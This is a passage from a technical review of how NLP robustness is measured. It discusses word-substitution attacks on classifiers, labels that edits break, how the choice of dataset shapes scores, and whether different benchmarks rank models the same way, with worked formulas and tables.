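Gupta and colleagues estimate GPT-4's error rate at 10% to 20%. To check it, one of them labelled 100 altered texts for each of two attacks on each dataset, excluding any that were incomprehensible or could reasonably have more than one label.

| Dataset | Attack | Texts set aside as invalid | GPT-4's agreement on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | TextFooler | 35% | 80.0% |
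| MNLI | DeepWordBug | 17% | 84.3% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 12% | 98.9% |
| AG News | DeepWordBug | 4% | 95.8% |

GPT-4 disagreed with the researcher on 16% to 20% of MNLI texts but on only 1% to 4% of AG News texts. GPT-4's errors may therefore explain part of the difference in how often labels changed in the two datasets. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 altered MNLI examples had a new correct label and that GPT-4 got one in five wrong. It would report a label change in 140 of the 700 examples that kept their label and in at least 240 of the 300 that did not, so the measured rate would be around 40% instead of the true 30%.

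The attack probably didn't cause some of these disagreements. In one MNLI pair, DeepWordBug turned "bait" into "bjit" in a sentence about Tommy taking the bait of a treaty. The dataset's label was neutral and GPT-4 chose contradiction. The typo is unlikely to have created a contradiction, so GPT-4 may well have disagreed with MNLI's label for the original pair too. The corrected measure still counts the pair as one whose label changed. Having GPT-4 label the original texts would have shown how often it disagreed with the datasets' labels before any attack.

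The texts that the researcher set aside pose a different problem because they have no correct label. TextFooler rewrote one sentence about defence policy as "BRED insinuated that the Department of Defends conservation polices and hints the same". GPT-4 will still label such a text, and if its label happens to match the original, the example counts as valid under the corrected measure.

### What broken labels do to comparisons between datasets

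If edits break labels more often on one dataset than on another, models tested on the first will look less robust. Let c be the share of edits that change the correct answer, and v the share of the remaining edits that fool the model. If the model always gives the new correct answer when the label changes, then

reported attack success rate = c + (1 − c) × v

If a model is equally robust on two datasets, attacks might succeed on 30% of the examples whose labels stay correct in each (v = 30%). Edits that change the correct label are also counted as successes. If they make up 40% of the edits on one dataset, the reported success rate there is 40% + 0.6 × 30% = 58%. If they make up 15% on the other, it is 15% + 0.85 × 30% = 40.5%. The 17.5-point gap comes entirely from the difference in how many labels changed.

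Incorrect labels can also distort comparisons between models on a single dataset. A model that ignored the change from "smiled" to "shuddered" would keep its old answer and be scored as robust, while a model that noticed the change and revised its answer would be marked wrong. An attack that produces many such edits gives higher robustness scores to models that miss changes in meaning.

Topic labels are probably more likely than inference labels to stay correct after words are changed, because several words in an article usually indicate its topic, while a single word can decide the answer in an inference pair. In one AG News story, PWWS turned "China 4th gold" into "chinaware quaternary amber". The text was nonsense, but it still mentioned weightlifting and the Athens Games, and GPT-4 still labelled it sports. RoBERTa wrongly labelled it science and technology.

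Sentiment labels also seem less likely than topic labels to stay correct after a text is altered. *LBA* (2026) introduces an attack that relies only on a model's final answer, and uses GPT-4o to check whether attacks of this kind work by changing the text's meaning. On its measure, where a higher score means better-preserved meaning, five attacks scored between 61% and 66% on film reviews, and three of them scored between 76% and 82% on AG News. GPT-4o was about equally accurate on the unaltered texts, at 91.5% for the reviews and 89.4% for the news, so the gap is less likely to come from GPT-4o being worse at judging reviews.

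Synonym swaps can also change the sentiment people see in a sentence. *Double Perturbation* (2021) searched near ordinary test sentences for new ones on which a synonym swap would change a classifier's answer. Three annotators labeled the sentiment before and after the swap in 100 successful attacks. It stayed the same for 85% of the original sentences but only 71% of those found by the search. A search for failures may tend to find sentences where the swap does change the meaning. If so, checking a random sample of swaps would make successful attacks look more valid than they are.

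### Checks from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work still relies on automatic similarity scores. *destroR* (2025) describes a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text that are supposed to preserve meaning. It acknowledges that no human annotators have confirmed that they do, and that its similarity model can overestimate the similarity of very short texts.

Human and automatic checks of altered texts can give very different results. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found the original meaning preserved in only 7% of the texts altered by its attack. They judged that the meaning had changed in 63% and that 30% were nonsensical. This was the worst result among the teams in that evaluation. The texts all came from one fact-checking dataset, and 96% of them targeted a RoBERTa model that had been trained on adversarial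 examples. Attacks may make more drastic edits against such a model, but the evaluation had too few examples from other models to show this. Like BAE, the attack used a language model to fill gaps in the text, and some of the replacements were antonyms.

An edit can change what a text means without changing its label, as in the weightlifting story, so the 7% is also not the rate at which labels survive. Testers need to be clear whether they are asking people to judge meaning or labels. Morris and colleagues criticise studies that ask whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes to sentences that differ by one word but mean different things. They would instead have people rate from 1 to 5 whether the edit preserves the meaning, and accept the edit only if the average rating reaches a set threshold.

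Fully rewritten examples may be more likely to keep their correct labels when a language model writes them than when a person does. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models rewrote personal statements to fool a classifier that separates truthful statements from deceptive ones. A separate group of 349 people then rated how realistically each version followed from a summary of the original. The human rewrites scored lower than the originals, but the models' rewrites did not. The researchers dropped the 70 worst human rewrites, about 24% of those remaining, before comparing the attacks.

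Rule-based edits can preserve correct labels even more reliably. *EST-PRM* (2026) applies such edits to written solutions to mathematics problems. Three experts checked 500 of the altered solutions without knowing which edit each had received. After an edit called step inflation, the final answer stayed the same in 99.2% of cases and the reasoning stayed valid in 96.4%. This approach suits mathematics because final answers are easy to compare, unlike the tone of a film review.

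Language models also seem to be better judges when the question is clear-cut. *FaithformBench* (2026) reverses the usual robustness test by altering steps in mathematical reasoning to make them invalid. GPT-5.2 and a human agreed on 95.9% of the edits that both checked. When the researchers removed every edit that the automatic judges had doubted, none of the main results changed by more than 0.01. Any perturbation study that uses a label judge could run the same check. Judges do much worse on some other tasks. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), four language-model judges rated the harmfulness of attacked models' outputs that another judge had already flagged. Their ratings matched human labels only slightly more often than chance.

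*DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, combines both kinds of judge. Two outside language models answer each altered question without seeing the reference answer, and the question is kept only if both get it right. People then review every remaining altered text and reject any change to facts, quantities or intent, even if the answer is still the same. This should remove most broken labels, but it also removes valid examples that either outside model gets wrong. The benchmark may therefore make those two models, and others that make similar mistakes, look more robust than they are.

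## How the choice of dataset changes the score

A model can look robust on one dataset and fragile on another, even when every test example has the correct label. The broadest evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tested 19 models on 101 pairings of training and test data.

The researchers kept only training datasets that appeared in at least four papers with an out-of-distribution or challenge-set test, which left 13. They fine-tuned every model on these datasets, usually three times with different random seeds, and averaged the results. Models too big for a single GPU got one run each.

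### The 14 solved pairings

A pairing counts as solved if at least one model scored above 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points on the other source, a margin that allows for random variation between training runs. The 14 pairings mentioned earlier meet this standard. According to the published results, eight of them were sentiment pairings, in which models trained on SST-2 or IMDB and then classified other film reviews or reviews from Yelp and Amazon.

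The other six were inference pairings, but five of these tested only a subset of a challenge set, such as items with double negatives. Some of the subsets are probably tiny. T5-11B scored 89.29% on one about nominalisation (turning verbs into nouns), which matches 25 right answers out of 28. The total of 14 pairings also depends on the cut-off. T5-11B just missed it on two other inference tests, losing 3.03 and 3.08 points, and allowing a loss of 3.5 points would have added at least four pairings.

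Scores differed more between the challenge sets. The table shows the best score on each set among models that had reached 85% on ordinary test data.

| Challenge set | What it contains | Best accuracy | Points below ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-IMDB | Film reviews that people edited to reverse the sentiment | 94.5% | 2.1 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | Sentence pairs with the same words in a different arrangement | 98.9% | None (6.8 above) |
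| HANS, subsequence | Second sentence is a run of words from the first | 70.3% | 21.9 |
| HANS, constituent | Second sentence is a complete clause from the first | 71.2% | 21.1 |
| ANLI, round 1 | Inference pairs that people wrote to fool a model | 66.0% | 26.1 |
| ANLI, round 2 | The same, against a stronger model | 53.5% | 38.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | The same, against stronger models again | 49.6% | 42.5 |
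| PAWS-QQP | Question pairs with nearly identical words, many with different meanings | 50.9% | 42.2 |

The two hard parts of HANS include sentences that contain the words of a claim without implying it. For example, "The judge near the banker slept" does not imply that the banker slept, and "If the judge slept, the banker left" does not imply that the judge slept. Gupta and colleagues also list 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which must be a mistake, since two of its three parts score around 70%.

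The choice of dataset can reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuned models are robust. Researchers who used only the eight solved sentiment pairings could conclude that these models have become robust, because the model that held up best on each pairing is on average 0.3 points more accurate on the unfamiliar reviews. Researchers who used ANLI, the two hard parts of HANS, and PAWS-QQP could conclude that the models are fragile, because even the best ones fall an average of 32 points short of their ordinary accuracy. Testing more models would not settle the disagreement, since both conclusions already draw on all 19.

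Models trained on IMDB lost at least 7.8 points on tweets, so sentiment was not solved on every dataset. Inference was not always hard either, since the best score on Breaking NLI, a challenge set about simple word meanings, was 97.9%. A dataset's task is a poor guide to how models will score on it, and it helps to look at more specific properties.

### Headroom

A high starting accuracy leaves more room for a drop, which can decide whether a pairing counts as solved. After training on Yelp reviews, T5-3B scored 98.6% on Yelp and 94.8% on IMDB. That loss of 3.8 points was the smallest any model had on this pairing, so the pairing counts as unsolved. After training on SST-2, T5-11B scored 96.0% on SST-2 and 95.3% on IMDB, a loss of 0.7 points, so that pairing counts as solved. The two models were almost equally accurate on IMDB, but T5-3B failed the criterion because its accuracy on Yelp was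 so high.

For the same reason, one of the weakest models sometimes had the smallest drop on a hard pairing in the results of Gupta and colleagues. When models trained on MNLI were tested on DNLI, a set of inference pairs from dialogue, the smallest GPT-2 dropped least, from 81.7% to 66.9%. T5-11B scored 91.5% on MNLI, so it could have scored several points higher than GPT-2 on DNLI and still dropped more.

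The 90% requirement is partly meant for cases like that of OPT-13B, which scored 78.8% on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to check against evidence, and 79.6% on a challenge version of it. Gupta and colleagues treat such pairings as undecided rather than as successes, because a gap may appear once in-distribution accuracy improves.

Differences between models are also harder to detect when scores are close to the maximum. If most models score around 95% on a test, a model that makes half as many errors scores only about 2.5 points higher, which is within the variation that Gupta and colleagues allow for.

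### Text length

A longer text gives an attack more words to replace. If each replacement had an independent 2% chance of changing the model's answer, an attack that tried one replacement per word would succeed on 33% of 20-word reviews and 98% of 200-word reviews. In practice, a long review usually repeats its verdict in several places, so each word tends to matter less.

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing long and short texts within one dataset, where the task and the training data stay the same. *DiffuseDef* (2024), which introduces a defence against word-swapping attacks, divides IMDB reviews by length and counts how often the TextFooler attack fails. TextFooler failed less often on longer reviews for every model except RSMI, a defence that protected long reviews better than short ones. With two other defences, InfoBERT and FreeLB++, it almost never failed on reviews of more than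 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). Length therefore usually raises the attack success rate, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model.

The effect of text length is much harder to see between datasets. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5% on short film reviews and 13.6% on IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long. Someone ranking the two datasets by length alone would have expected a large gap, but other differences between them may have cancelled out the effect of length.

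*TCAB* (2022) gathered 1.5 million successful attacks from 12 methods on six datasets. It plots the attacks against text length as a running total, which can only go up, so the plot cannot show whether the success rate rises with length. It also reports that the share of words an attack changed was only weakly correlated with how often the attack succeeded.

Time limits have the opposite effect on the score. *VertAttack* (2024), which tests an attack that writes words vertically, gave the attack an hour per text and counted it as a failure if it ran out of time. Such a limit makes models look more robust on datasets with long texts, as do the query limits discussed earlier.

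The number of words in a text is also only a rough guide to how many can be replaced. Names and figures rarely have the near-synonyms that TextFooler needs, so a news item full of names probably gives it fewer words to replace than a film review of the same length full of adjectives. Short texts aren't necessarily safe. *VertAttack* gives an average length of 8 words for CoLA, a dataset of sentences that a model must judge grammatical or ungrammatical. An attack has few words to change in such a sentence, but changing any one of them may affect the grammar.

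### The number of possible answers

When an edit destroys all the useful information in a text, the model can only guess. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on a two-way sentiment test and 25% on AG News, which has four topics. A model that starts at 95% on both can therefore lose 45 points on the sentiment test and 70 on AG News, so the same damage produces a larger drop on the dataset with more classes.

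This floor does not apply to a search attack, which can push accuracy well below chance. More classes might still help the attack by adding wrong answers, any of which counts as a success. But the four topics of AG News also differ more clearly from one another than the three labels of MNLI. Gupta and colleagues' results cannot separate these influences because the number of classes changes along with the task. Separating them would take an experiment that merged or split the classes while keeping the texts the same.

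The effect of guessing on fixed tests is easier to remove. With k possible answers and an accuracy of a, the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score that a model has covered is

(a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

| Challenge set | Possible answers | Best accuracy | Share of the distance from guessing to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, subsequence | 2 | 70.3% | 41% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 3 | 66.0% | 49% |
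| ANLI, round 3 | 3 | 49.6% | 24% |
| PAWS-QQP | 2 | 50.9% | 2% |

The last two sets look equally hard on plain accuracy, but after the correction the best model still shows some skill on the third round of ANLI and almost none on PAWS-QQP. The correction also reverses the order of difficulty of the first round of ANLI and the subsequence part of HANS. Averaging raw accuracy over two-way and three-way tests therefore understates how badly models do on the two-way ones.

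### Shortcuts in the training data

Models can raise their in-distribution accuracy by relying on a shortcut, or spurious correlation, such as word overlap in natural language inference. If the out-of-distribution (OOD) test data contains the same pattern, accuracy stays high there too, so two datasets that share a flaw can make a model look robust. If the pattern is missing from the test data or points to the wrong answer, accuracy drops sharply. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), who surveyed work on OOD generalisation, warn that such shortcuts may artificially inflate models' accuracy.

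Word overlap is the most likely explanation for the result on PAWS-QQP. Questions that share most of their words are usually duplicates, and a model trained on QQP can do well by learning that rule alone. PAWS-QQP consists of pairs for which the rule is unreliable.

Some shortcuts matter less than they used to. MNLI-hard contains the examples that a simple classifier gets wrong when it sees only the second sentence of each pair, so models can't rely on telltale wording in that sentence. The best model still scored 88.4% on it, about 3 points below its ordinary accuracy.

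Gupta and colleagues also trained T5-11B on WANLI, an inference dataset that crowd workers and a language model produced together. They consider it higher in quality than MNLI or SNLI. This model did not show the large drops that the others had on the three parts of HANS and on two challenge versions of SNLI. We would expect this result if the training data caused the failures on HANS.

The WANLI model's low ordinary accuracy complicates the comparison, however. It scored only 78.3% on its own test data, and Gupta and colleagues waived their 85% requirement to include it. They judged it by the difference between its ordinary accuracy and its challenge-set accuracy. The best score on the constituent part of HANS was 71.2%, from a model whose ordinary accuracy was 21.1 points higher. With the same HANS score, the WANLI model would have dropped only 7.1 points. Better training data may well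 have helped, but the lower starting point would have shrunk the drop anyway.

Models that learn the same shortcut should fail on the same examples. When Jin and colleagues gave edited texts that one model had misclassified to two other models, those models misclassified them more often in natural language inference than in text classification. Shared shortcuts would explain this, but so would edits that changed the correct label, which are common in natural language inference.

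### Distance between the sources

One would expect a model to lose more accuracy the more the test source differs from the training source. Some of Gupta and colleagues' results fit this well. Models trained on IMDB did slightly better on Amazon reviews than on IMDB, but lost at least 7.8 points on tweets.

Some drops are harder to explain. After training on MNLI, T5-11B lost 1.3 points on SNLI, while every model lost at least 14.8 on DNLI. MNLI includes transcribed speech and SNLI, which is based on image captions, does not, so someone guessing beforehand might have expected DNLI's dialogue to be closer to MNLI. Unless researchers measure distance from the training data separately, for example by comparing vocabulary, they risk calling a source distant simply because models did badly on it.

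The distance between two datasets also can't explain why the direction of a test matters, because it is the same both ways. The smallest version of OPT gained 1.9 points when it was trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp, but every model lost at least 3.8 points in the other direction. Yelp reviews are probably easier to classify, which makes a model look more robust when it is tested on Yelp than when it is trained there.

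The training sources of prompted models are usually unknown, so researchers may have to assume that a test is out-of-distribution, as *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) openly does for its two benchmarks. If a model had seen the test or similar text during training, the benchmark would make it look more robust than it is.

### A study that found little effect

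Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains*, reached a different conclusion about datasets. They studied classifiers on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Many of these are fine-tuned from other models on the site, and the researchers call a sequence of such models a fine-tuning chain. They selected 20 models and ten pairs from 45,688 text classifiers, with each pair consisting of an upstream model and a downstream model fine-tuned from it. They attacked all 20 models with six methods, using 100 texts from each of four datasets.

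Attacks succeeded 52.7% of the time on average, ranging from 30% to 78% depending on the model. The choice of attack made a noticeable difference, and TextFooler and PWWS succeeded most often. The paper reports that the choice of dataset had a "limited impact" on the average. Fine-tuning mattered more. In the eight pairs with a BERT-type architecture, the downstream model's attack success rate was 16.8 points higher on average, but it was lower in the two pairs based on Electra, a model that learns to spot replaced words.

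Qin and colleagues' finding about datasets conflicts less with Gupta and colleagues' results than it seems to. Qin and colleagues used SST-2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Amazon reviews, which all involve deciding whether a review is positive or negative. SST-2 also takes its sentences from the Rotten Tomatoes collection. Gupta and colleagues' solved pairings include every combination in which a model was trained on SST-2 or IMDB and tested on another of these four sources. Both studies suggest that review datasets are fairly interchangeable, but Qin and colleagues' study does not cover inference or topic classification.

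#### What an average can hide

Averaging over attacks hides a dataset effect if the effect runs in opposite directions for different attacks. In an invented example, typos work better on short reviews, where the misspelled word may be the only one that shows the writer's opinion, and synonym swaps work better on long reviews.

| Attack success rate | Short reviews | Long reviews | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
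| Typos | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Synonym swaps | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Changing the dataset moves every individual result by 20 points, but the averages show no effect of dataset or attack. A researcher can detect this interaction by taking one cell, subtracting the averages for its row and column, and adding the overall average. For typos on short reviews, this gives 60 − 50 − 50 + 50 = 10 points. The result would be zero if dataset and attack affected the score independently.

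Qin and colleagues report averages by attack and by dataset, but not the 24 combinations, so readers cannot make this check from the published figures. They may well be right that the attack matters more. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) also reports a clear difference between attacks, with TextFooler consistently succeeding more often than another attack, A2T, against models such as BERT, RoBERTa and GPT. But the dataset could still affect the score even if the attack has a large effect.

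The choice of models could also have diluted any effect of the dataset. Judging by their names, about half of the 20 models were built for another language or for a task other than sentiment, including two Japanese models, a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets and two classifiers of suicide risk. Such models are likely to be wrong about as often on one set of English reviews as on another. Qin and colleagues also do not explain what counts as a correct answer when a suicide-risk classifier receives a film review.

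Their formula would make this worse. They define the attack success rate as the share of all altered texts that the model gets wrong, including any that it got wrong before the attack. If C is the accuracy before the attack and s is the usual attack success rate, and no edit turns a wrong answer into a right one, then

reported rate = (1 − C) + C × s

If a model answers half the questions correctly on each of two datasets, and altering the questions makes it fail on 10% of those it got right in one dataset and 30% in the other, the real difference is 20 percentage points. A score that also counts the questions the model got wrong before they were altered gives failure rates of 55% and 65%, which halves the reported difference to 10 points.

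The small number of texts also adds uncertainty. Twenty models and six attacks produce 12,000 attempts per dataset, but these use only 100 different reviews. Results on the same review tend to be correlated. When a text defeated an upstream model, it also defeated the downstream one 78.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 71.3%). Attacking more models with the same 100 reviews therefore adds much less information about a dataset than attacking more of its reviews. Qin and colleagues report no significance test for the differences between datasets, so "limited impact" could mean a small effect or one that the study was too small to measure precisely.

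### Choosing datasets for a test suite

Two suites from 2023 tried to choose OOD datasets more rigorously. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that earlier tests were mostly too easy to measure robustness accurately. Their suite, BOSS, has five tasks: sentiment, toxic language, inference, identifying names in text, and finding answers in a passage. Each task has one large training dataset, such as Amazon reviews or MNLI, and three OOD test datasets. They preferred test datasets that differed from the training data and on which a baseline model's performance dropped sharply. Kumar and Mishra say that DynaSent, one of the sentiment datasets, was built with adversarial methods to create examples that ordinary sentiment models might misclassify.

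*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes its training data from GLUE and uses 13 public datasets as out-of-distribution tests for 21 models. Gupta and colleagues point out that, for models trained on MNLI, GLUE-X includes SNLI and a second MNLI test set, both of which good models already handle, but leaves out DNLI. Natural language inference scores on GLUE-X therefore tend to be higher than they would be if DNLI were included.

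BOSS has the opposite problem. It chooses datasets because a model does badly on them, which biases any estimate of how much accuracy models usually lose. Suppose the baseline model loses 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 15, 20 and 26 points on a task's eight candidate datasets, an average of 10. On a suite made of the three hardest, its average loss would be 20.3 points.

The same choice can make other models look more robust than the baseline. Part of each drop comes from the dataset and would recur with any model, while the rest comes from the baseline's own weaknesses and from chance. If the shared part accounts for 70% of the variation between datasets, another model with the same average loss over all eight should lose about 10 + 0.7 × 10.3 = 17.2 points on the chosen three. It would appear about 3 points more robust only because the datasets were chosen using the baseline's results.

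A sharp drop in score may also come from the labels rather than from a lack of robustness. Suppose one dataset labels all swearing as toxic and another labels only insults aimed at a person. A model trained on the first will do badly on the second even if it correctly applies the rule it was taught. Choosing datasets because they produce large drops makes a suite more likely to include mismatches like this, as well as datasets with many wrong labels. Researchers need to check that the labels mean the same thing in both datasets before treating the drop as a weakness of the model.

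There is still a good case for using hard datasets to compare or improve models. The best models score too close together to separate on a solved pairing, and Gupta and colleagues recommend unsolved pairings for new research for much the same reason. BOSS is suited to finding out which models perform best under difficult changes of source, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a company should expect to lose when its classifier is used on a new kind of text.

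Researchers could avoid much of the bias by choosing datasets for their source and dissimilarity before running any model on them. If they want to select for difficulty, they can also publish the performance drops on the rejected candidates, or select with one group of models and report results for another. The selection also goes out of date. Kumar and Mishra still presented BOSS as a notable effort in 2025, but its datasets were chosen in 2023 because a baseline model performed poorly on them, and a newer model may perform poorly on a different set.

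## Whether different datasets rank models the same way

A company choosing between classifiers may not need to know how much accuracy each will lose on unfamiliar text, as long as the best one stays the best. Rankings can stay the same while scores fall, because they depend only on how models score relative to each other. If model A leads model B by 3 points, a harder test reverses their order only if A loses over 3 points more than B does.

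Romanou and colleagues found both outcomes. The table shows the average accuracy of six models over six multiple-choice benchmarks when the questions are unaltered, contain typos, or have five quotation marks added at each end.

| Model | Unaltered | Typos | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 74.0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
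| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 58.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.2% | 21.9% |

Typos lowered every model's score by between 7.1 and 9.3 points, which left the order unchanged. The quotation marks lowered the largest Qwen model's score by 4.6 points and the 8B model's by 16.5, so the 8B model fell behind the 4B one.

### Kendall's tau and concurrence

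Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both datasets put the same one ahead. If C pairs keep their order, D pairs reverse, and there are n models, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

A tau of 1 means that the rankings are identical, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that as many pairs reverse as keep their order. Tied scores need a slightly different formula. Here are four invented models on two datasets:

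| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 71% |
| B | 88% | 74% |
| C | 85% | 60% |
| D | 79% | 63% |

Four models make six pairs. The two datasets rank A and B in opposite orders, and also C and D, but they rank the other four pairs the same way. Kendall's tau is therefore (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33, even though both datasets rank A and B above C and D.

The share of model pairs that two datasets rank in opposite orders is (1 − τ) / 2, which is often easier to interpret than τ. If two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbouring models, τ is 0.67 with four models but 0.99 with 23. A swap at the top of the ranking lowers τ by the same amount as one at the bottom, so a high value doesn't guarantee that both datasets have the same best model.

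The concurrence of two datasets is the correlation between a group of models' scores on one and their scores on the other. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) takes this measure from a 2021 study of question answering by Liu and colleagues, and mostly uses Kendall's tau as the correlation.

### Four datasets for one ability

Sun and colleagues tested whether datasets designed to measure the same ability rank models the same way. They chose compositional generalisation, which is related to OOD robustness and is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. SCAN, one of the datasets, contains commands such as "turn left after jump twice", which a model must convert into a sequence of actions.

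SCAN and a second dataset, COGS, were generated by rules, while people wrote the questions in GeoQuery and Spider, which a model has to translate into database queries. The researchers divided the data into training and test sets using eight strategies, such as training on short examples and testing on long ones, which gave 18 splits. They trained six kinds of model on each split: the pretrained models T5 and BART; a Transformer and two LSTMs (an older type of network) without pretraining; and Neural-BTG, which was designed for compositional tasks.

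The average concurrence (tau) over all 153 pairs of splits was only 0.22, which means that, on average, two splits agreed on which of two models was better in about 61% of comparisons, when chance would give 50%. Some disagreement comes from randomness in training. When the researchers compared rankings from the same split with different random seeds, the average concurrence was 0.76, so they lowered their threshold for high concurrence to 0.7. Only 10 of the 153 pairs reached it.

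Some of the disagreements were large. T5 and BART were close on the part of COGS that tests new combinations, scoring 82.9% and 78.6%, but on a SCAN split that tests new uses of "jump", T5 scored 95.0% and BART 0.4%.

Splits of the human-written datasets agreed with one another much more (0.54) than splits of the synthetic ones did (0.22), and mixed pairs agreed least (0.19). There were only two datasets of each kind, and both human-written ones involve database queries, so this is weak evidence that human-written tests are more trustworthy. When all four datasets tested generalisation to longer examples, the synthetic COGS agreed with GeoQuery (0.54) more than GeoQuery agreed with Spider (0.23). SCAN's concurrence with the other three was close to zero, so the low agreement may be due more to SCAN than to synthetic data in general.

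Very low scores could also explain why datasets rank models differently. On one SCAN split, five of the six models scored between 0.0% and 1.1%, so their order is mostly noise. Sun and colleagues checked for this and found almost no correlation between the average accuracy on a pair of splits and their concurrence (r = 0.026). A linear correlation could miss a problem that occurs at both very low and very high accuracies, but they also saw no pattern when they plotted the data.

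Changing the vocabulary alone altered the ranking. When the researchers replaced some words with invented ones, the pretrained models lost a lot of accuracy and the others did not. Concurrence between the original and edited versions was 0.54 to 0.69 on GeoQuery and below 0.3 on SCAN. The pretrained models probably benefited from having seen the real words before, which has little to do with combining them in new ways.

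### Agreement beyond general accuracy

Concurrence can also be misleadingly high. More accurate models tend to do better on most tests, so two datasets can rank models similarly without testing for the same weakness. This effect should have raised the average that Sun and colleagues found, so it can't explain why that average was low.

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues tried to remove the influence of general accuracy. They fine-tuned four OPT models (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and three from the newer open family OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion) for natural language inference, using 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. They dropped examples labelled neutral, so guessing would score 50%.

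They tested each model at several checkpoints, which are points during training. Each test covered the dataset it was training on and seven OOD sets: whichever of MNLI and SNLI it was not training on, HANS, ANLI, PAWS, RTE (a general inference test), SciTail (school science) and WNLI (working out what a pronoun refers to). They then measured the agreement between OOD sets as follows:

1. At each checkpoint t, record the in-distribution accuracy sₜ and the accuracy on each OOD set.
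2. For each OOD set, fit a curve f that predicts its accuracy from sₜ.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual accuracy. The remainder is the residual, eₜ = OOD accuracy − f(sₜ). This resembles effective robustness, except that the baseline comes from the same model at other points in training instead of from other models.
4. Take two OOD sets and correlate their residuals over the checkpoints. The result is called a partial correlation.

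The table gives an example of this, using invented numbers and straight-line fits. The prediction is 25 + 0.5s for set 1 and −10 + s for set 2.

| Checkpoint | In-distribution | Set 1: actual / predicted | Set 1 residual | Set 2: actual / predicted | Set 2 residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 57 / 55 | +2 | 49 / 50 | −1 |
| 2 | 70% | 58 / 60 | −2 | 59 / 60 | −1 |
| 3 | 80% | 63 / 65 | −2 | 75 / 70 | +5 |
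| 4 | 90% | 72 / 70 | +2 | 77 / 80 | −3 |

The raw accuracies on the two sets have a correlation of 0.85, because both rise as training goes on. But the residuals have a correlation of −0.67, so when this model does better than expected on set 1, it tends to do worse than expected on set 2.

Boglioni and colleagues found no overall pattern in the correlations between OOD sets. Two sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not show consistently stronger agreement, and training on SNLI instead of MNLI made no substantial difference. The main results used a flexible curve, and using straight lines instead made little difference. The researchers conclude that a single OOD set is not enough to judge how well a model generalises.

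That conclusion seems right, but some of the sign changes may be noise. After training on 128 MNLI examples, all four OPT models scored between 46% and 53% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, about what guessing would give. If a model guesses throughout training, its residuals are random, and so is the sign of their correlation. Neighbouring checkpoints are also very similar, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten separate models would.

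The study also covers only one task and two model families, and its training sets were so small that the 13B OLMo2 model reached just 61.2% on MNLI itself. The researchers could not establish whether the models had seen any of the test sets during pretraining.

The main limitation for anyone choosing a model is that the correlations are computed across training checkpoints. They show whether a model that improves unexpectedly on HANS during training also improves unexpectedly on PAWS. Someone choosing between finished models needs to know whether the one that does better on HANS also does better on PAWS, and that could have a different answer.

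The published accuracies allow a rough check of this second question. For the seven models trained on 128 MNLI examples, Kendall's tau is 0.71 between SNLI and RTE but −0.43 between SciTail and PAWS. Every OPT model beat every OLMo2 model on SciTail, and every OLMo2 model beat every OPT model on PAWS. General accuracy doesn't explain this, since the largest models of the two families scored almost the same on MNLI:

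| Model | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 48.6% |
| OLMo2 32B | 87.4% | 53.7% | 66.9% |

Models within a family have a lot in common, so the 12 reversals between families are closer to one finding than to 12 independent ones. Still, a researcher using only SciTail would have recommended OPT, while one using only PAWS would have recommended OLMo2.

### Prompted models and reworded questions

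Most of the evidence on prompted models comes from comparing a benchmark with a reworded version of itself, which is supposed to keep the subject matter and correct answers the same. We would therefore expect model rankings to agree better than between different datasets such as SciTail and PAWS.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, using five paraphrases of each question written by GPT-4o mini. On average, models changed their answer between wordings on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The researchers then built 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking a wording at random for each question. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on these versions than on the original, 5 scored about the same and 1 scored higher. The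 rankings barely changed on any of the six benchmarks, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.9 between the original ranking and the one based on each model's median score.

The method favours stable rankings because taking the median over 1,000 versions reduces the effect of any particular wording, and because the random choice sometimes picked the original question. Even so, a tau of 0.9 would allow 28 of the 561 pairs formed by the 34 models to reverse order. The four best models had average accuracies of 84% to 87%, so a high tau does not show which of them is best.

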